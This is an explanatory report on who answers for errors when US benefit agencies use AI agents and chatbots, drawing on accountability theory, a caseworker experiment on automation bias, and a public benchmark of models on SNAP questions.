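# Accountability gaps when governments use AI agents whose errors officials cannot see

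## How a benefit decision is made and who answers for it

Government agencies decide who receives food assistance, medical cover and unemployment pay, and a growing number use artificial intelligence in that work. Some give their staff a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions or summarise documents. Others are starting to use AI agents, systems built on language models that plan and carry out several steps, such as searching records or updating a file, without a person approving each one. Decisions still carry the name of an official or agency, who often cannot see when the system has made an error.

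When a wrong decision harms someone, it can be hard to say who should have acted differently. An accountability gap exists when nobody can fairly or effectively make any person or body answer for the harm. Such gaps existed before AI, and comparison with an ordinary decision made entirely by people makes it easier to see what AI adds to them.

### One application, from intake to appeal

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) provides food assistance in the US, funded mainly by the federal government and run by the states. Suppose a mother of two applies. She earns $900 every two weeks at a warehouse, or about $1,950 a month.

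An applicant files a form, and a caseworker (a person who helps applicants or handles their cases) registers it and interviews her. Someone then checks her payslips, rent and identity papers against what she stated and against wage records. The next step is the eligibility determination, the official decision on whether a person qualifies for a benefit and how much they get. US federal law reserves this step for merit personnel, state civil servants who hold their jobs under a merit system. An eligibility worker is a person with the legal power to make this decision.

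Suppose the eligibility worker mistakes the two-week payslip for one week's pay. The worker then calculates the applicant's income as $3,900, twice the actual amount and well above the basic federal limit for a family of three, and denies the application. The agency sends the applicant a notice with the reason and the appeal deadline, and no money reaches her benefit card. If she appeals, a hearing official who took no part in the denial looks at the payslips, asks the agency to explain its arithmetic, and can reverse the decision.

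Offices divide the work differently, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Step | Who acts | Who supervises | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Caseworker | Office supervisor | Office manager, for lost or late applications |
| Document checks | Caseworker or eligibility worker | Unit supervisor | The worker, inside the agency |
| Eligibility determination | Eligibility worker | Unit supervisor, and reviewers who re-examine a sample of cases | The agency at a hearing; its head before legislators and federal officials |
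| Notice | Computer system, with wording from policy staff | Policy and IT managers | The agency |
| Payment | Payment contractor | The agency's contract manager | The agency, and the contractor under its contract |
| Appeal | Hearing official | Head of the hearings office | The agency, before a court |

The supervisors are part of a chain of command that runs from the front-line worker through managers to the agency head and minister. Authority passes down the chain and reports pass up, with less detail about each case at each level. The worker has the payslip, the supervisor sees the case only if it is part of a sample, and the agency head sees figures such as the payment error rate, the official measure of SNAP overpayments and underpayments as a share of spending. The mother's wrongful denial does not affect that rate, which covers only households that receive benefits.

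### Answering, blame and payment

Being listed in the right-hand column of that table is not enough to make anyone accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, which may be an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, since many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to punish anyone. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information. Bovens therefore distinguishes transparency from accountability. Publishing error figures can help a forum judge an agency, but it does not make the agency accountable if no such forum exists.

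The mother's appeal passes this test, with the agency as the actor. The worker who misread the payslip answers to a supervisor, if at all. Bovens calls this the hierarchical strategy. Outsiders question the top managers, who question the middle managers, and each manager is first an actor and then a forum. A court may instead hold the organisation liable without asking which official did what. Bovens considers it morally most adequate to judge each official by their own contribution, but a forum must then find out what each of them did.

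Having to answer for an act, being to blame for it and having to pay for it are different things, and in SNAP they can fall to different parties. Had the worker made the opposite mistake and granted too much, the state would have had to answer to federal reviewers, and the worker might have been to blame. Yet the mother could have had to repay the money, since states recover overpayments from households even when the agency caused them. Thompson points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that one official can also be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation. Matthias observes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when no particular person is at fault, society usually spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. A family that wrongly loses its food assistance bears the cost first, and may never appeal.

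A person can have a duty to answer for something without being at fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Blame is harder to establish. On the account Matthias adopts, a person is responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding the action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. Drawing on Aristotle, Thompson (2017) similarly argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people are responsible for what they cause unless they act in ignorance or under compulsion.

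Office workers usually learn that an output may be wrong from a failure signal, which is any sign available at the time, such as a warning, a low confidence score or a refusal to answer. (A confidence score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches actual accuracy.) The pay period printed on the mother's payslip was such a signal. The worker could have noticed it and had the power to correct the figure, so some blame seems fair.

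When the system gives no warning of an error, the worker opens the file and sees only one line, monthly income $3,900, with no payslip beside it. The worker can still reject the figure but has no reason to. The supervisor sees less of the case than the worker does, and the agency head sees none of it. The vendor, the company that built or runs the system, has probably never heard of the family. Each of them can truthfully say that nothing pointed to an error.

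Ignorance is a better excuse for some of the people involved than for others. Thompson accepts it only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable and they should have known it. An agency head who buys a system that gives no warnings, knowing that such systems make mistakes, therefore has a much weaker excuse than the worker who relied on it one afternoon.

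### The same application with an AI agent

How much of this changes depends on what the agency lets the agent do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which takes its cases from online platforms, data protection and finance, distinguishes goal autonomy from solution autonomy. The human user sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. In doing so, the agent may use software tools or other AI systems and act directly on outside systems.

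Suppose an AI agent has the goal of getting the mother's application ready for decision. At intake, it reads the form and writes to her for missing papers. During the document checks, it opens the payslips, searches the wage records, settles any discrepancy and enters a monthly income in the file. It then applies the programme's rules and drafts the determination and the notice. Once the eligibility worker approves the result, the agent can start the payment or send the denial. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. The determination therefore looks the same on paper as before. The main change is in the document checks, where nobody may have read the payslip, and a mistake made there appears to the worker as an established fact.

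Baum and colleagues explain why adding more human review has limits. If a person checks each action, the agent loses the autonomy the agency bought it for. If a person checks only overall patterns, harm may occur before a pattern is visible, and here that could mean dozens of families with wrongly doubled incomes. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, objects to relying on a human in the loop because this person often comes at the end of a chain of decisions and cannot see the assumptions behind the output. Reviewers may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when their own knowledge or other evidence contradicts it. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will rubber-stamp decisions, but they hold the employer responsible for preventing this through training and procedures.

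The appeal process also stays formally the same, but the agency brings weaker evidence to it. A caseworker who misread a payslip can say so, whereas a language model asked to explain its reasoning will produce a plausible account that, Reed and colleagues warn, has no necessary connection with the truth. The agency may therefore only appear to meet its duty to explain. A log of the files the agent opened and the numbers it entered is better evidence, but the agency will have one only if it required the log beforehand.

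Knowledge is also spread across more organizations than it was. The company that trained the model knows some of its typical failures but not how a county office will use it. The vendor that adapted it may keep what it knows confidential. The agency, as deployer (the body that uses the system in its own work), understands its cases but may know very little about the model. Reed and colleagues add that some faults come from the interaction of several suppliers' components and show up only in use. They would keep the deployer primarily responsible and give each supplier duties that match what it knows and can prevent.

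### Does anyone have to be left over to blame?

Matthias gave the most pessimistic answer in 2004. He argued that a manufacturer ordinarily hands control of a machine to its operator through the manual, after which the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But if the machine keeps learning in use, neither can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over such a machine to justly be held responsible, and he called this a responsibility gap.

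Matthias's argument fits a benefit agency only in part. An agency can usually test a fixed version of a model on old cases before using it on new ones, which was not possible with a lift that rewrote its own rules every week. Reed and colleagues do, however, report concern that agents drift as interactions accumulate. Matthias also thought that society could not realistically do without learning machines, but benefit offices can, since their staff read payslips for decades. Somebody chose to hand that task to an agent and had control over that choice, even if nobody controlled the agent's later steps.

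Other philosophers reject the premise. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) disputes that technology creates a responsibility gap, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, finds an abundance of responsible agents, which brings its own difficulties.

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. This problem arises even without AI. Part of Thompson's answer is to describe the failure more narrowly. No one official is clearly responsible for a family losing its food assistance, but a failure to test the agent on two-week payslips can be traced to a particular office. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it would clear everyone involved. Even so, he concedes that an organisation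 can do more harm than its members can fairly be blamed for.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes that after a failure an independent inquiry should separate individual errors from structural defects, and that named overseers should then monitor the structure. If they neglect this duty and the structure fails again, it will be clear whom to blame. He cites as a warning the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to assign individual blame. Its report recorded that "information was not shared", so a reader who wanted to redesign the offices concerned could not tell who had failed to share it.

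Matthias and Thompson worry that no one will be blamed, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the nearest employee will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps they needed, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The press blamed human error. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. The press focused on the pilots' confusion.

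Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that no dose had been given. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain, and blame went to the manufacturer. It seems that a confusing signal can expose an operator to more blame than no signal. Three accidents cannot prove that, and Elish also offers another explanation, which is that investigators had months to trace the Therac-25 fault before the public heard of it. Benefit errors also tend to surface slowly, but the eligibility worker has signed the decision. In that respect the worker resembles an airline pilot, whom US regulations make directly responsible for the aircraft no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

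The most confident reply to all of this is that institutions can always assign responsibility to people if they set out to do so. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility drains away because people wrongly treat an AI system as a moral agent. They regard every such sink as the result of design decisions. A bureaucracy can punish and reward officials, who care about their jobs and their liberty, but it cannot deter software that an operator can rewrite or delete. Their framework has three rules:

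1. Keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Make sure that the people who use a system can verify its outputs.
3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

Schmitz and Bryson accept that nobody can legitimately blame a person for an output that person could not verify. Under their rules, therefore, the worker who sees only $3,900 on the screen is not to blame, and whoever designed that screen is the one accused of negligence. They consider verification always feasible in a bureaucracy, because a person can compare inputs with outputs without understanding how the model works.

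Even when a check is feasible, it may take too much work. To verify the mother's income, the caseworker has to open the payslips and redo the sum, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Matthias raised the same difficulty about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, since nobody would need the machine if an expert were there to check every result. To reduce the work, an agency can show the payslip next to the figure, or follow Baum and colleagues and set in advance the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to a person, for instance when payslips and wage records disagree by more than a set amount. Such a rule creates a failure signal and gives whoever wrote it something definite to answer for, but it catches only the kinds of error that person anticipated. Catching other errors depends on what a caseworker notices in the few minutes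 available for each case, and in at least one experiment caseworkers could not judge a chatbot's accuracy.

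## An experiment on caseworkers who could not judge a chatbot's accuracy

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules of SNAP. Most of the caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggested answer with each question, and the researchers controlled how often that answer was right. This let them observe how trained people respond to wrong advice that isn't marked as wrong.

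These caseworkers help people work out whether to apply and then complete the application, often across a dozen or more programmes, but they do not decide cases. Eligibility workers in government offices, who do, have more training on SNAP and cover fewer programmes, so the results do not carry over directly to them. Bad advice from a nonprofit can still leave a family without food assistance, and the mistake is harder to trace than a wrongful denial. If a caseworker wrongly tells a mother that she earns too much, she may never apply, which leaves her with no denial to appeal and no agency required to explain a decision.

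### How the test worked

The researchers first built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to draft questions around the mistakes that state agencies make most often, according to federal quality-control data. Experts with SNAP auditing experience revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are 60 or older or have a disability can do so.

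Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 questions. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared gradually on the screen as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected answers from two OpenAI models beforehand and, with the experts' help, picked the most helpful correct answer to every question and the most plausible wrong answer to 35 of them. By choosing which one to show, they set the accuracy of each caseworker's suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

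### Gains on average, losses after wrong advice

The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. The researchers had deliberately made the questions hard, and guessing would have produced a score of 20% to 25%. Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions averaged 70%. Their gain increased with the chatbot's accuracy, from 8 percentage points with a low-accuracy version (53% to 73% accurate) to 24 points with a medium one (80% to 93%) and 27 points with a high one (96% to 100%).

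An almost perfect chatbot therefore raised caseworkers' accuracy by only three points more than a medium one did. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until about 80% and then fell behind it, because they left much of the correct advice unused. Even when the chatbot showed them the correct answer every time, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

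To measure the effect of a single suggestion, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions for which they had an incorrect suggestion available. These questions were harder than the rest.

| Questions | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| 11 medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| 20 hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |
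| All 35 | 18.5% | 38% | 73% |

The paper says wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points, although the rates it reports, 38% and 18.5%, are 19.5 points apart. The drop was largest on easy questions, where caseworkers got three out of four right unaided but fewer than one in three after a wrong suggestion. This is the study's clearest sign of automation bias, since many of the people who answered wrongly would have known the answer without the suggestion. The study had only four easy questions, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell at every level of difficulty.

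### Agreement by habit

After the test, caseworkers estimated what share of the chatbot's suggestions had been correct. The Pearson correlation between their estimates and the true shares was 0.04. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose in a straight line with the chatbot's accuracy, −1 that they fell in a straight line, and 0 that there was no straight-line relationship. A caseworker's estimate therefore gave almost no information about how accurate the chatbot was.

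More than half of the 94 caseworkers had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, and such clustering can lower a correlation. But their behaviour also suggests that they could not judge accuracy. On average they reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots or between the start and the end of the test. A caseworker's past agreement was a better predictor, with each extra percentage point associated with a chance of agreeing with the next suggestion that was about 0.7 points higher. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

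Habit can explain both the harm from wrong suggestions and the plateau. Someone who accepts about seven in ten suggestions, whatever their quality, will accept too many from a bad chatbot and too few from a good one. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau mainly to a lack of trust. They expect that as chatbots improve, caseworkers' failure to use correct advice will be a much larger problem than their acceptance of wrong advice. However, the two kinds of mistake raise different questions about accountability.

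### Whom to blame for 352 wrong answers

Suppose an office uses a tool that is right 85% of the time, the score a real chatbot got on the study's multiple-choice questions. This example is only illustrative, because it applies the rates from the 35 harder questions to every suggestion. Of 1,000 suggestions, 850 are right and 150 are wrong.

| | 150 wrong suggestions | 850 right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
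| Caseworker's answer is right | 28 | 620 |
| Caseworker's answer is wrong | 122 | 230 |
| Wrong answers to expect without the tool | 93 | 527 |

The tool and the caseworker were both wrong in 122 cases. About 93 of these answers would probably have been wrong without the tool, so it accounts for roughly 29 extra errors. On hard questions, a supervisor could not fairly blame the caseworker, who had no sign that the tool was wrong and whose colleagues mostly would not have known the answer either. On Thompson's reasoning, the manager who chose the tool has a weaker excuse, because its 85% accuracy made such errors foreseeable. On easy questions, the supervisor can reasonably ask why the caseworker abandoned an answer that most colleagues know. But individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation when accuracy falls from 75% to 30% across a whole group.

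In the 230 cases where the tool was right, the caseworker looks more at fault, because the correct answer was on the screen and they chose another. Inattention may explain some of these errors. In the study, 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check, although they were not significantly less accurate than the others. But an office that asks staff to use their own judgement is asking them to reject some suggestions, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles had no reliable way of knowing which. It would be fairer to question whoever gave them the tool without a way to check it.

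If the supervisor punishes caseworkers for rejecting good advice, they will learn to accept every suggestion. On these numbers, total errors would then fall from 352 to 150, but the 150 would include 28 wrong suggestions that caseworkers had corrected, and the human check would be only a formality. The supervisor also needs a record of each suggestion beside the caseworker's final answer. Without one, the office can attribute all 352 mistakes to caseworkers but cannot tell which came from accepting wrong advice and which from rejecting good advice.

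### The real chatbot and a summary that was wrong

The experiment was inspired by a chatbot that Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had developed for caseworkers. The chatbot draws on vetted sources and links each answer to them. When a question is out of scope, it can reply that it does not know the answer, which is a clear failure signal. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. Evidence on whether it made their work less burdensome was inconclusive.

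Nava's own staff took part in both the pilot evaluation and the experiment, alongside researchers from Cornell and Georgetown. The evaluation's main result is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. That figure appears to come from the experiment, where accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, a relative gain of about 43%, and not from advice given to real clients. In live use, a caseworker who sends one prompt a week also has little chance to learn where the chatbot tends to make mistakes.

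For *Fault Lines*, a British study, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals about AI in public services, mainly in local councils, between June and August 2025. One participant described a social worker who did catch an AI error. She had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment, and when she read the summary, she found that it "called out something completely different". If she had not read it, the participant said, the client might not have received the right care plan.

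The story is second-hand and gives few details, but it suggests why she succeeded where the caseworkers in Los Angeles often failed. She could compare the summary with the original, while the caseworkers had only a short client profile and whatever they remembered of the rules. Near misses are also discovered only when someone notices the error. According to Lyu and colleagues, councils rarely discuss error rates and pay little attention to near misses, so they cannot reliably tell how many bad summaries staff have accepted.

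If the social worker had missed the error, she would probably have been the first person questioned about the care plan. In services for children with special educational needs, participants described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. They also said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT without formal training, and one complained that the policy on responsible use was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". A manager who has offered neither training nor a safe alternative has little basis for putting all the blame on an employee who misuses such a tool.

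### Do trained officials do better?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Professional training may therefore help, although cadets are not benefit officials and may differ from the public in other ways. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, which may be a greater danger than following bad advice for an eligibility worker who receives a finished file.

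*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine earlier studies but not in four others. Those four had all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the advice. That cannot fully explain the Los Angeles result, because wrong suggestions still misled professionals who were tested on a programme they knew. However, the test was not fully realistic, since no client depended on the answers and caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

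Staff did better in older research on child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a tool that scores reports of possible child neglect and presents evidence that staff were able to override many wrong scores. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites further field studies in which caseworkers recognised bad scores and either overrode them or manipulated the tool's inputs. They could probably do this because they knew things about a family that the score left out. When Moon and colleagues tried language models on case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency, the models missed developments that call for a social worker's judgement, which is where staff most wanted help. An experienced worker may be able to supply what the models miss, but only with independent knowledge of the case.

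### Green's argument against mandatory review

Many governments require a person to review what an algorithm produces (see the sections on US federal rules and European law). Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person be free to override the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

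He first argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve them without checking, and none of the policies defines meaningful review. People who are free to override a machine tend to do so in the wrong cases. In London, for example, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

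Green next argues that if review does not catch errors, requiring it makes a poor tool look safe to adopt and turns the front-line reviewer into what Elish calls a crumple zone. Agencies and vendors can then praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the reviewer when they do not.

Green's main example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the first known US case caused by faulty facial recognition. Police arrested a Black man solely because of a match that was clearly incorrect. All three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation, and the chief reported that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The poor match was a signal of failure that the officers could see, so some blame for them seems fair. But the department's leadership had a much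 stronger signal about the whole system and kept using it, so unclear signals cannot explain why the two officers were the only people who faced consequences in Green's account.

The experiment in Los Angeles gives a reason to doubt the first step. Caseworkers who had the final say over a chatbot's suggestions did much better than caseworkers who had no chatbot, and even the low-accuracy versions helped. In the example of 1,000 suggestions, the tool reduces wrong answers from 620 to 352. So a reviewer who is bad at catching errors can still give clients better advice with a flawed tool than without it.

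But the gain came from the tool's correct answers, not from the caseworkers' checking. They corrected 28 of 150 wrong suggestions and gave wrong answers after 230 of 850 right ones, which is close to the pattern of bad overrides that Green describes. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green thinks that automating most of it may be appropriate and that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Multiple-choice questions are closer to that kind of decision than casework is, because their facts are already settled, while a real caseworker has to find out things such as whether the client has a second job.

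Green's evidence also comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check at the time. SNAP rules are written down, so a reviewer with enough time can check a suggestion against them. Taking all responsibility away from front-line staff also has a drawback. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. Feeling accountable can help only if staff have information to examine.

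The reply does not refute the second step of Green's argument. He says that even if human review worked well, it could still draw attention away from those who decided to use the system. He proposes that agencies justify a tool in writing before adopting it, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. The study by Gosciak and colleagues is close to the kind of experiment he proposes. An agency head who had signed such a report would have to defend its evidence after a failure, and could not simply blame the person who clicked "approve".

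### Warnings, confidence scores and citations

Gosciak and colleagues discuss several remedies but tested none. The simplest is a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. A general warning applies equally to all 1,000 suggestions, so it cannot help anyone find the 150 wrong ones. If it led caseworkers to set aside one suggestion in ten at random and rely on their own knowledge, then at the study's rates they would avoid about 3 errors and make about 30 new ones. The researchers also worry that warnings may reduce trust in accurate advice, and they report limited evidence that warnings work. A warning may also protect the vendor more than the client, because the vendor can say afterwards that the caseworker knew the risk.

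A confidence score can do more, because it varies from one suggestion to the next. Suppose a well-calibrated tool marks 200 of the 1,000 suggestions as 50% likely to be right. About 100 of the 150 wrong suggestions would be among them, and the caseworker would have 200 answers to check instead of 1,000. Rejecting all 200 and answering unaided would lower accuracy, because unaided caseworkers got only 38% of such questions right, compared with 50% for these suggestions. The score is useful only if caseworkers can look up the rule or ask someone who knows it. Gosciak and colleagues add that scores may fail to improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. A score would at least help a supervisor assign blame. A caseworker who passed on a 50% suggestion without checking it ignored a warning, whereas a wrong answer marked 95% would be a reason to question the vendor and whoever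 tested the tool.

Verbatim citations let the caseworker check the answer against the quoted rule. In the question about medical travel, the rule would show that the deduction is for older or disabled clients, and the caseworker could check whether the client is either. But a genuine quotation can accompany a wrong answer if the rule does not fit the client. The study's caseworkers did poorly on questions that depended on details such as age, disability or type of employment, getting 33% right unaided and 7% right after a wrong suggestion.

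Citations also help only if people read them. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that users trusted the tool more than a broad Google search because every answer showed its sources. They also valued its speed when a client was sitting in the office, and wanted a "last updated" date on each answer because they feared passing on old rules. A list of sources can raise trust even if nobody opens them. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Checking sources also takes effort, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more effort. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy as well as their trust.

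They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the questions that matter most to a client, such as those about eligibility. A manager would have to decide on a list of these questions, and would be the person to ask if a family lost its benefits because one was left off.

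## How AI models perform on benefit questions and whether they show their errors

A manager who draws up such a list has to know which questions AI models tend to get wrong. Since June 2026, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has publicly measured this for the questions people ask when they apply for SNAP or try to keep it. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, developed it with the Center for Civic Futures, which funds experiments with technology in public services, and the nonprofit Code for America.

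### What the scores measure

The benchmark has 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each one pairs an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, with facts about the client that are revealed only if the model asks for them. SNAP policy experts validated a rubric for each scenario, which lists an average of six or seven things that a reliable reply should contain. One AI model plays the client and another grades the conversation. Vals AI publishes scores on a random half of the scenarios.

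A model's score is the share of rubric criteria it meets, so a score of 77% does not mean that 77% of its answers are right. A reply can meet six of seven criteria and still miss the one that decides the case. The grading is also imperfect, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. On 124 criteria that experts had rated, the grading model agreed with the experts 80.6% of the time, and it was too strict about twice as often as it was too lenient.

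Vals AI first tested 12 models under four conditions, with these average scores:

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation helped far more than web search. Suppose the mother in the earlier example writes that she earns $900 and asks whether she qualifies. The model has to guess whether she means a week, two weeks or a month unless it can ask her. The size of the gain from conversation is uncertain. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Vals AI reported an average of 42.9% for a single reply without search and 50.0% for a conversation, a gain of 7 points compared with 24.5 in the current version. The two versions have similar averages (56.3% and 58.4%) when models have both conversation and search, which is the condition closest to how people use them.

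When Vals AI updated its ranking on 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 76.93%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (74.90%) and Wonder Full (73.75%). It was still first on the company's overview page, *Vals Public Sector*, in late November. Newer models do not always score higher. The later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, about ten points less than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 took about half an hour per question, which is too long for a caseworker to wait while meeting with a client.

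### Local procedures, new rules and rules that interact

The SNAP experts who worked on the benchmark found that models did badly on three kinds of questions. The first kind depended on what a particular state, county or local office does, for instance when a client has missed an interview and wants a new one. The second kind involved some recent changes to the law. Congress tightened the rules for non-citizens in July 2025, and models averaged only 51.7% on questions about citizenship and immigration status. Models did better on questions about exceptions to the work requirements, which changed at the same time, perhaps because people had discussed them more online. The third kind combined several rules, such as who counts as part of the household, which deductions apply and what the state's income limit is.

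Some topic scores are based on very few questions. Denials had one of the lowest averages, 41.2%, but only three questions covered them. The 54.8% average for income is more reliable because it is based on 43 questions. Income is also what the eligibility worker got wrong in the mother's case. Median scores were 57.9% for county-run programmes and 59.9% for state-run ones, so county-run programmes were not clearly harder.

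Strong and weak models mostly struggled at the same stages of a SNAP case. This makes the manager's list easier to write, because a topic one model handles badly is likely to be hard for the next. It also makes a second model less useful as a check on the first.

The benchmark covers general-purpose models that rely on their training and the public web. An agency's own tool may do better if it can search internal manuals. Vals AI recommends narrow tools of this kind, validated against real clients' questions before use. The scores also concern advice to clients and do not directly measure how well models determine eligibility. A disproportionate share of the questions come from California and New York, and too few concern immigration.

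The scores also do not distinguish a model that admits it cannot find an answer from one that states a wrong answer as fact. In one published conversation, a client asks how long leftover benefits stay on the card after a case closes in Missouri. Federal rules let a state remove unused benefits either 274 days after each deposit or after 274 days without activity on the account. According to the experts' rubric, Missouri counts from the deposit. The model replied that it could not determine which method Missouri used, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password, and advised the client to plan for the stricter one. The reply met three of five criteria, although it clearly told the client that the answer was uncertain and gave safe advice. A reply that stated the wrong method as fact could have met just as many. The ranking does not show how often each kind of reply occurs,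 although the difference largely determines whether a caseworker who passes on an error is to blame for it.

### Why a wrong answer can look like a right one

A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. The text is equally fluent whether the rule it states is current, outdated or invented. When a database has no matching record, it returns an empty result that anyone can see. A model trained mostly on data from before July 2025 may instead describe the old rules for non-citizens fully and clearly, perhaps with a link to a page that used to be correct.

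A confidence score could mark such answers if it were accurate. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the standard formula:

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here N is the number of answers, nᵢ is the number in group i, aᵢ is the share of those answers that are correct, and cᵢ is the group's average stated confidence. Σ means adding the results for all groups.

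Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 230 are wrong. It attaches 95% confidence to 700 answers, of which 620 (88.6%) are right, and 70% confidence to the other 300, of which 150 (50%) are right. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the answers: 0.7 × 6.4 + 0.3 × 20, or about 10.5 percentage points.

A second tool, equally accurate, gives all 1,000 answers a confidence score of 77%. Its calibration error is zero because exactly 77% of the answers are right, but the score is useless to a caseworker because it is the same for every answer. The first tool is overconfident throughout, but the answers it scores at 70% contain 150 of the 230 errors, so a caseworker would know where to look. The office needs a score with good discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers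 measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to whether answers are right gets 50% on this measure.

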